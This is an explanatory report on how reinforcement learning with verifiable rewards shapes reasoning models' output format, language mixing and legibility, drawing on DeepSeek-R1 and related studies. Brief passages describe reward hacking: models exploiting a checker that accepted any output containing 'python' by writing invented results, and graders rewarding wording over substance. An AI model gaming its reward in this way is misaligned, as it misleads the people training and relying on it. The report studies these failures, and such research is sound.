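# Malformed outputs, language mixing and unreadable reasoning as warning signs in the training of reasoning models

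## What are reasoning models trained on, and what form must their outputs take?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers to teach it to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model's outputs are scored and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by the source of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is based on people's preferences, usually through a second network trained to predict them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program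 scores the output by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests.

Most open reasoning models are now trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). They trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The program takes little compute to run, needs no human labels, and for a long time seemed hard to exploit. But it checks only a small part of what the model writes, and the rest can change in ways nobody intended. Developers have seen answer tags break, tool calls stop parsing, two languages mix in one chain of thought, and reasoning become unreadable. Whether any of this means that a training run is going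 wrong depends on which parts of the output affect the reward.

### One training step

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, learned without any example solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions. A fixed template around each question instructed the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The model then wrote 16 outputs per question, 512 in all, each up to 32,768 tokens long (and twice that late in the run). One complete output is called a rollout; for a model that uses tools, a rollout is the whole sequence of turns. The model picks each token partly at random, so the 16 rollouts for a question differ, and some may reach the right answer and others not.

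Next, a parser, which is ordinary software, extracts the contents of the answer field, and a checker compares them with the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, a mathematics checker converts both answers to a standard notation and tests whether they are equal, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. The result is usually a reward of 1 or 0.

An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into an update. For output *i* in a group of *G* outputs to the same question, it computes an advantage:

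```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all are correct, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the group gives no training signal. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for models that reason about images and video, drops such groups.

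The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities, and adds a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

Each output has a single advantage, which applies equally to every token in it. If a correct output happens to contain a stray phrase in Chinese, the update makes that phrase more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. Over many groups, the updates to the phrase tend to cancel out if it is equally common in correct and incorrect outputs, but they add up if it is more common in correct ones, for whatever reason.

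### Well-formed and broken outputs

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In the template of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-formed output for that sum would look like this (with ‹ and › in place of ordinary angle brackets):

```
‹think›
332.419 − 993.538 = −661.119
−661.119 + 740.756 = 79.637
‹/think›
‹answer› \boxed{79.637} ‹/answer›
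```

Here is a broken version, which lacks only the tag that closes the reasoning:

```
‹think›
332.419 − 993.538 = −661.119
−661.119 + 740.756 = 79.637
‹answer› \boxed{79.637} ‹/answer›
```

When a model leaves its reasoning block unclosed, a human reader still finds the right answer at once, but a parser that looks for the end of the reasoning doesn't find one. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the documentation for a widely used training library, illustrates a format check with nearly the same example, in which a closed block scores 1.0 and an unclosed one scores 0.0.

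Many training systems also make the accuracy score depend on the format check. Nguyen and colleagues require the model to close the reasoning block exactly once, with text before and after the closing tag, and to put exactly one box after it. Otherwise, accuracy counts as zero, even if the boxed number is correct. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also scores correctness only after the format passes. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore usually gets little or no reward, and GRPO treats it much like a wrong answer. One exception is the Hugging Face library, where the accuracy function is separate from the format function. The library's own example gives full marks to a boxed fraction with no reasoning tags.

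Even when the tags are right, a checker can mark a correct answer wrong. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the answer key gave 448/15625 and the model wrote 0.028672. The two are equal, but the checker marked the answer wrong. The same checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers. *TinyV* (2025) reports that, on another dataset, 38.5% of the responses a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct.

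Errors like these can affect a model's style. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected correct answers whenever the output used a common marker for displayed formulas. Their models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic. They learned it later than models trained with a checker without this flaw, but about as well in the end. A change in form can therefore be just an adaptation to a parser that rejects certain formatting.

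Tool calls have a stricter syntax. To search a mailbox or run a command, a model has to write a request that software can read. The software then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The format differs between model families. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 put a JSON object with a name and arguments between two tags, according to parser code on docs.rs. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists separate parsers for XML-style calls, DeepSeek's own tags and several other formats.

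Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained Qwen models as agents for coding and office work, and they print failed tool calls beside the form that their parser accepts. In that form, a call that searches a mailbox for invoices would look like this:

```
‹tool_call›
‹function=search_mail›
‹parameter=query›invoice‹/parameter›
‹/function›
‹/tool_call›
```

In one of their rollouts the model tried to look up the description of a mail tool, but shortened the name of the inner tag:

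```
‹param=tool_names›["gmail_get_message"]‹/param›
```

The parser rejected this call, no tool ran, and the model received an error message about incomplete parameter blocks. Its next repair put a tag in the wrong place, and the parser rejected that too. The rollout continued this way, with 65 rejections in 130 turns, and ended with a reward of zero. A single bad call doesn't have to ruin a rollout the way a missing answer tag does, because the model loses only a turn and can try again.

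Software can rule out such errors by blocking every token that would break the syntax, a technique called constrained decoding. The *Tool Calling* manual for vLLM, a popular program for running models, promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one" in this mode. In vLLM's automatic mode, the model writes freely and a parser picks calls out of the text afterwards, so calls can be malformed. The model also has to learn to place the tags. *ParaVT* (2026) reports that the opening tool-call tag in Qwen3-VL is a single token, and argues that reinforcement learning strengthens such a tag more easily than one spelled out in several tokens. In the most extreme case, which *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls structural collapse, the output shrinks to a tool-call tag and an end-of-turn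 marker, with no request in between.

### Format, language and legibility

Malformed outputs, language mixing and unreadable reasoning concern three different properties, and developers measure each differently, though it is easy to group them together as "the output looks wrong".

Format validity is the share of outputs that the parser accepts. Training software can calculate it exactly at every step with almost no extra computation, but it measures only whether outputs parse. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental model whose score on one set of tasks that need several tool calls in the same message fell from 69.5 to 0.5 after reinforcement learning, even though its calls parsed correctly. The model had learned to make one call per turn because its training environment always answered a call before anything else could happen. In 95 of the 96 cases that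 the developers examined, it made the missing call a turn later.

Language consistency is the degree to which the chain of thought stays in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A language classifier can also measure it. Both methods give estimates. A word count depends on what the program treats as a word, which is hard to define in formulas and in scripts without spaces. An average also hides short lapses. For example, a chain of two thousand words with twenty stray Chinese words still scores 0.99.

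Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow the reasoning, and the choice of measurement method matters most here. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (entirely easy to follow). They grade only outputs with correct answers, so that a confused attempt at a hard problem does not count as illegible. The scale also requires the reasoning to be in the language of the prompt, so a clear argument in the wrong language scores 0 and the measure overlaps with language consistency. To check the measure, they scrambled good chains of thought, for example by encoding them or rewriting them in an invented language, and the scores fell to half the maximum or lower.

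In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead gave a weaker model the first part of a chain of thought and recorded whether it could finish the problem. The two methods can produce very different results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues, but came eleventh of twelve models in the main ranking by Roytburg and colleagues, even though it was the most accurate of the twelve. The likely reason is that readable prose can still skip steps a weaker reader needs. However, Emmons and colleagues grade missing steps separately, and GPT-OSS-120B did well there too (96.7%), so the difference is probably not just due to how each paper defines legibility. Neither method measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

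A reward for correctness alone directly constrains only the output's format, and only as far as the parser needs to find the answer or run the tool. It affects language and legibility indirectly, when they change the chance of a right answer. For example, a model that reasons in three languages gets the same reward as one that writes a clear proof, provided both give the correct final answer.

DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for using the tags but deliberately put no conditions on the text between them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, and it wanted to watch the model's reasoning develop undisturbed. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had found such graders open to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. Later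 evidence supports that caution. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward once the experimenters rephrased its responses, because much of what the grader had rewarded was wording.

### When a change of form is a warning

These properties can serve as warning signs only if they change before the training reward does, or independently of it. Where the accuracy score depends on the format check, a drop in format validity lowers the reward in the same step, so tracking validity helps to locate the fault but gives no advance notice. A correctness reward does not measure language or legibility, so these can change independently of it, but separate evidence is needed to show that such a change means anything.

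Malformed outputs can also appear before the reward falls, if the grader is lenient. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade some of their office tasks, and it penalized invalid tool calls too lightly. At step 93 of training, one rollout received the full reward of 1.0 despite 90 parser rejections in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 rollouts of that task type had rejections, and by step 97 the reward had collapsed. Counting rejected calls would have revealed a problem in the step 93 rollout that was not visible in its reward. However, this is only one rollout, and on these figures the warning would have come at most a few steps before the collapse.

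Training can also fail while the outputs keep the required form. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted any output that contained the word "python". Their models began writing Python-like code with invented results, and true accuracy fell almost to zero while the checker kept giving rewards. Their sample output for the sum above starts in English, continues with a few lines of commented code and a made-up result, and gives its answer, −33.054, in a box. A second, correct checker, whose scores were not used in training, exposed the failure.

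## What did DeepSeek observe in R1-Zero, and what did it change?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made language mixing and unreadable reasoning widely known, but its training went well by its main measure. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and gave equal weight to the rewards for accuracy and format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. (The first version of the paper gave the model's final accuracy as 71.0%.)

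The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, shows that some of the model's progress came from solving more of the hardest problems. On a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while on the hardest it climbed from about 55% to about 90%.

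### What happened to the text

The wording of R1-Zero's reasoning changed along with its scores, although no reward scored the wording. Three people listed words that suggest rechecking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and DeepSeek counted them in the outputs. The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. An intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" in the middle of its algebra. Outputs also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so part of the rise may reflect more text.

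DeepSeek names two faults in R1-Zero's output, poor readability and language mixing, and describes them only briefly. Responses could mix several languages or lack the formatting that helps a user find the answer. After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave the final answer without an explanation. So "poor readability" covers both presentation and hard-to-follow reasoning, and DeepSeek doesn't separate the two.

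In its accounts of training and evaluation, DeepSeek also doesn't report what share of R1-Zero's outputs mixed languages or give a readability score for its reasoning. There is no such figure for the base model, so we can't tell from R1-Zero alone whether reinforcement learning caused the mixing or the base model already did it. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, so others can measure the finished model, but they can't tell from the final weights when during training the mixing appeared.

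Some of the benchmark scores in the supplement come closer to the question. All are percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese contest mathematics | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | edits to existing code | 12.2 | 53.3 |
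| IF-Eval | following instructions about format | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | responses to general requests, as judged by another model | 24.7 | 87.6 |

IF-Eval is the most informative of these because the base model was also tested on it, scoring 58.6. After 10,400 steps with a format reward, the model was worse at following format instructions in general. It had learned to use one pair of tags, but that skill didn't transfer to other format instructions. IF-Eval was a held-out metric, meaning it measured something the training reward didn't score, and it fell while the rewarded skill improved.

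The AlpacaEval judge saw only the text after R1-Zero's reasoning, which tended to be a bare answer, so the score doesn't measure how readable the reasoning was. The Aider score may also reflect output format more than coding ability. Aider required changes in a "diff" format, and R1-Zero scored far higher (43.2%) on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software.

R1-Zero beat its more readable successor on two of the reasoning benchmarks, by about nine points on the Chinese contest and four on the science questions. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that readability reduces accuracy, but the scores make it hard to treat R1-Zero's messy text as a symptom of poor reasoning.

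Repetitive output did accompany a failure to improve. Before the large runs, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and both tended to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer. The supplement gives no repetition rates, so it is unclear whether the repetition came before the lack of progress or only alongside it.

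### DeepSeek's explanation

The *Nature* supplement says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained mostly on Chinese and English data, and that this "might be the cause" of R1-Zero's language mixing in the absence of a reward for language consistency. The reinforcement learning questions were also all in Chinese or English. DeepSeek added detail about the kinds of data it had used in response to comments from the journal's reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

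This plausibly explains why R1-Zero was able to mix languages. A network trained on a lot of text in both languages can continue a sentence in either, and R1-Zero had no supervised examples to teach it to stay in one. But the pretraining data stays the same throughout a run, so it can't by itself explain why mixing would increase as training goes on. For that to happen, the updates must favor mixed outputs, or at least fail to suppress them. DeepSeek doesn't explain that part.

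### How DeepSeek changed the training

To train DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from R1-Zero's base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of long chains of thought before any reinforcement learning, a step it calls a cold start. It made these examples largely from R1-Zero's outputs. It sampled several outputs per question and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, then cleaned up the text, following instructions that included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

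Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. According to the supplement, the motive was mainly product design, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid personal pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential beyond people's current ideas of good reasoning.

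When reinforcement learning resumed after the cold start, chains of thought often mixed languages again, particularly when the training questions were in more than one language. DeepSeek responded by adding a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

If a model answers an English question with a chain of thought of 400 words, 20 of them Chinese, the language reward is 380/400, or 0.95. DeepSeek adds this directly to the accuracy reward, so a correct answer with that chain of thought gets 1.95. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English gets 1, the same as a correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese.

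The penalty usually looks small next to the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose that all 16 outputs to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and the last is the one with 20 Chinese words. With the accuracy reward alone, this group would give no training signal. With the language reward added, the group's average is about 1.997 and its standard deviation about 0.012, so the mixed output gets an advantage of about −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 16 would get from the accuracy reward. So on questions the model already answers reliably, even a few stray words can lead to a strong correction. On harder questions, where right and wrong answers are both common, the advantage depends mostly on accuracy, and the same few words have little effect.

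The reward did not remove every problem. After this stage, DeepSeek used the model to generate examples for another round of fine-tuning and found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and kept only correct answers. It doesn't say how many it discarded for each reason. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

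DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on the combined set instead of continuing with the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning. Any tendencies that model had acquired could reach the next one only through text that had passed the filters. This fix is much less targeted than the language reward, and it makes it hard to tell how much of R1's readability came from the reward and how much from the filtering.

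A second stage of reinforcement learning combined checks on reasoning problems with scores from networks that predict human preferences. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the harmlessness score covered the whole output.

In this stage DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed, and lower values favor the more likely tokens more strongly. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that higher temperatures had produced incoherent text at this point in training. But when DeepSeek evaluated its reasoning models by always taking the most likely token, which amounts to a temperature of 0, they repeated themselves more, so it tested them at 0.6.

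The temperature change matters when incoherent text is used as a warning sign, because the same weights can produce readable text at one temperature and nonsense at another. Comparing outputs from two points in a run therefore means little unless the temperature is the same. Lowering the temperature can also make outputs look healthier without changing what the model has learned.

By the end of this process, R1 wrote more readably than R1-Zero and scored far higher on IF-Eval. DeepSeek links the higher score to the instruction-following examples in the later training stages. Language mixing remained a known limitation for questions in languages other than Chinese and English.

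### The test of the language reward

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on examples from its own pipeline. The supplement doesn't explain why DeepSeek used this model instead of R1, but a likely reason is that it needed less computing power, since training R1 took 512 graphics processors about 80 hours.

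Over about 5,000 steps, language consistency gradually declined in the run without the reward and stayed stable in the run with it. DeepSeek doesn't give exact values, but its chart's scale for consistency runs from 0.86 to 1.00, which suggests that even at its worst the model kept roughly six words in seven in the target language. The average doesn't show whether every output contained a few foreign words or one output in seven was entirely in the other language.

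According to the supplement, accuracy on AIME problems was comparable in the two runs, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the language-consistency reward. The plotted LiveCodeBench scores all fall between 38% and 50%, and that range includes the progress within each run, so the loss was probably a few percentage points at most. DeepSeek accepted it because people prefer text in one language.

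This experiment is better evidence than anything DeepSeek published about R1-Zero, because it tracks language consistency through a run and changes only the reward. It suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model toward mixing languages even after fine-tuning on examples that DeepSeek had filtered to exclude mixing. It is also evidence against treating a decline in language consistency as a sign of failing training, at least in mathematics, where the model whose consistency declined did about as well as the other.

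It is less certain how far the result applies to R1. The 7B model is about a hundredth of R1's size and comes from a different pretraining run, and the chart has only one curve for each condition, so we can't judge how much of the small coding difference is due to chance. In the full pipeline, accuracy on LiveCodeBench's hard problems rose at every checkpoint that DeepSeek reports, from 17.1% for R1-Zero through 23.2%, 30.4% and 33.2% to 34.4% for R1. Any harm from the language reward was therefore too small to stop the overall improvement, but without a full-size run that omitted the reward, we can't know what R1 would have scored. The coding loss is consistent with the idea that switching languages sometimes helps a model reason, but it is weak evidence on its own.

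## Does language mixing show that training is going wrong?

Language mixing usually doesn't show that training is going wrong. In most experiments that tracked both mixing and accuracy, mixing increased while accuracy rose or held steady, as in DeepSeek's test with a 7B model. But the term covers several behaviors, and two of them, very frequent switching and random foreign characters, have some connection with wrong answers or a deteriorating model.

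Training may weaken the model's habit of staying in the prompt's language, and its reasoning may be getting worse too. If so, accuracy should fall as mixing rises. Mixing could instead be a useful or harmless habit that a reward for correctness doesn't discourage. In that case, accuracy should not fall as mixing rises, and forcing the model to use one language should either change accuracy little or reduce it.

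### Four kinds of mixing

Some language mixing is quotation, where a model reasons in one language and copies phrases from the prompt in another. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. Quoting the prompt in its original language, or translating it, was a common reason for switching. For example, a model given an Arabic problem might reason in Chinese and repeat the question's Arabic wording while working out what it means.

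In a steady switch to a stronger language, the model does most or all of its reasoning in a language it handles better than the prompt's. In the same collection, most prompt languages led to reasoning mainly in English, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, which isn't closely related to any of the three.

Some switches are brief, lasting a word, a phrase or a sentence. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, give the example "the ratio of 相似 [similar] triangles". They also found English technical terms and stock phrases, such as "wait a minute", inside Chinese reasoning.

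Random foreign tokens are unrelated to the text around them. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, includes chains of thought in which a single Ethiopic or rare Chinese character appears in the middle of a discussion of brackets and underscores.

A single mixing rate combines all of these, and the choice of rate can reverse a comparison between models. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek's models the 500 competition problems of the MATH500 benchmark in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 switched languages on more of the problems than R1-Zero did (27.1% against 10.9%), but a smaller share of its tokens were in a language other than the prompt's (0.38% against 0.82%). R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in the other language longer when it did. Neither model switched on the English versions of the problems.

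These figures supply some of what DeepSeek's own account leaves out, though they may understate how much R1-Zero mixes languages. Li and colleagues always chose the model's most likely next token, which they suggest could explain why R1-Zero mixed languages less than DeepSeek had described.

Lin and Jurgens avoid the problem by measuring the balance of languages separately from the density of switching, which is the share of neighboring words that differ in language. A 1,000-word output that is half English and half Chinese, with one switch in the middle, has a density of about 0.001. An English output of the same length with 50 scattered Chinese words has a density of about 0.1. DeepSeek's consistency score would instead rate the half-Chinese output as more mixed. If the target language is English, that output gets 0.5 and the one with scattered words gets 0.95.

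### When mixing increases

Li and colleagues trace Chinese-English mixing to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On the Chinese MATH500 problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of cases after pretraining alone. After supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, it switched in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, switched in 77.4%, and its successor QwQ-32B in 29.2%. Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because the reasoning models differ from the others in more than the reinforcement learning stage.

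Training a model to imitate reasoning examples can also increase mixing. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its reasoning examples, without further reinforcement learning. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and computed the entropy of the distribution of languages, which is zero if all the lines are in the same language and grows as they spread over more languages. On logic puzzles in six languages, average entropy rose from 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.23 for the fine-tuned version. So if one model mixes languages more than another, reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause.

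Checkpoints from a single run give more direct evidence. Li and colleagues tested Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model that other researchers had trained further with GRPO, on English MATH500 problems:

| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
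| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

This supplies the step missing from DeepSeek's explanation. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than unmixed ones, so GRPO reinforced them, including their language switches. The average score over all responses rose from 0.32 to 0.69, while mixing rose from a quarter of responses to all of them. A developer who stopped the run when mixing passed 50% would have stopped by step 400, at an average score of about 0.48.

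The table is weaker evidence that switching caused the higher scores. At step 1,200, the responses in one language did better. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so the sample may have been as small as 64 responses, in which case only nine were in one language at that step. The comparison also appears to pool different questions. A starting switching rate of 25% is surprisingly high for English problems, on which two larger distilled DeepSeek models never switched.

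Models also mix languages more on harder questions. Wang and colleagues tested twelve models on puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Entropy mostly rose as they added characters to make the puzzles harder. On exam questions in 15 languages, the distilled 70B model's entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. It was also higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, even when the other subjects were about as hard for the models.

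Language mixing will therefore probably increase when a run moves on to harder problems, even if the model hasn't changed. The only way to distinguish a change in the model from the effect of harder problems is to test each checkpoint on the same questions.

Li and colleagues describe QwQ-32B-Preview switching from Chinese to English when it got stuck, often without reaching the right answer afterwards. The difficulty of the problem may well have caused both the switch and the failure. Mixing is compatible with good reasoning. Among the six puzzle languages, DeepSeek-R1 mixed most in French, with an entropy of 0.48, and it still solved at least 89% of the French puzzles at every level.

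### Drifting into a stronger language

The clearest case of a steady switch comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which calls it cross-lingual collapse. The experimenters translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese. They then trained three small models on each language with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, which makes fifteen runs. Six of them show the range:

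| Model | Prompt language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in prompt language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Chinese | 25.5% | 59.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

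Accuracy rose in all fifteen runs. In seven of them, the share of words in the prompt's language fell below 15%, and each of those seven gained more accuracy (17 to 45 points) than any of the other eight (1 to 16 points). In these runs, a collapse in the use of the prompt's language looks more like a sign of fast progress than of trouble. Part of the pattern is due to OLMo 2, a model trained mostly on English, which accounts for five of the seven runs and had the most room to improve because its starting scores were so low.

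As in the checkpoints above, the model sometimes reasoned in English, those solutions were correct more often, and GRPO reinforced them. In the Ukrainian Llama run, the reasoning switched to English between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy rose sharply over the same steps.

Harder training problems can trigger the switch away from Korean. After 2,000 steps on the Korean word problems alone, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the experimenters mixed in harder mathematics, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without the harder problems. Harder data could raise accuracy on its own, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

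Before training on Chinese problems, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 46.4% of the test problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only when they were asked in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* interprets this as the model using its stronger English reasoning to answer Chinese questions, without having become much better at reasoning in Chinese.

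The model was less accurate when it kept to the prompt's language. When the experimenters lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 in the Ukrainian run, the model kept 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian but reached 65.6% accuracy instead of 70.9%. Training on four languages at once had a similar effect, with 79.6% Ukrainian words and 63.5% accuracy. Lower temperature also reduces exploration in general, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. A model with stronger skills in the prompt's language may be able to improve without switching. An 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 8.3 points on the Chinese problems with 90.8% of its words in Chinese.

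The preference for English also seems to exist inside the models. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate layers into the token they would produce if processing stopped there. When the distilled 70B model read Hindi puzzles, most of these tokens were in Latin script, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written reasoning.

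For Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models, the correlations between the written language and the model's internal preference ranged from 0.72 to above 0.99. They cover only seven levels of difficulty, though, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The finding shows that the two match, but not that one causes the other. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that the switch is a breakdown.

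Whether the switch counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. These runs went well if the goal was correct answers, but if Ukrainian speakers were supposed to be able to follow the reasoning, the run failed at that even as its accuracy improved. Only the language measurement showed this failure. Rewards for staying in the prompt's language are aimed at keeping the reasoning readable for those users.

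### Does forcing one language hurt?

If language mixing were only a defect, suppressing it shouldn't lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this in QwQ-32B-Preview with constrained decoding that blocked every English word but allowed mathematical notation, so the model could reason only in Chinese. On the Chinese MATH500 problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). However, on 118 fill-in problems from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese.

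The blocking itself could have caused the MATH500 loss. If the model has written half a sentence in Chinese and its next word would be "Cauchy", the software forces a less likely word, and the model then has to continue from text it would not have written. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may reduce performance in this way.

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on three distilled DeepSeek models, blocking whole scripts instead of languages. Average accuracy on their logic puzzles was:

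| Prompt language | No constraint | Prompt's own script only | Latin script only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Japanese | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The first three rows are only weak evidence that blocking is harmless as long as the model may use the prompt's script. The models mixed languages little with English and Chinese prompts, so the software rarely had anything to block. They mixed a lot with French prompts, but French and English share a script, so they could still switch to English.

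The Hindi row is more informative because the constraint changed a lot there. Allowing only Hindi's script nearly destroyed performance, while allowing only Latin script raised it from 0.35 to 0.59. So the effect of blocking scripts on accuracy depends on which language the model has to use, as the gains on the entrance exam problems also suggest.

Some of the 5.6-point drop in accuracy could come from forcing the model to use unlikely words. A good control would be to block equally likely words without changing the language and measure the drop. Even without this control, the experiment is evidence against the idea that mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview was mere noise. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned to reason in Chinese from the start might not lose accuracy without the English words.

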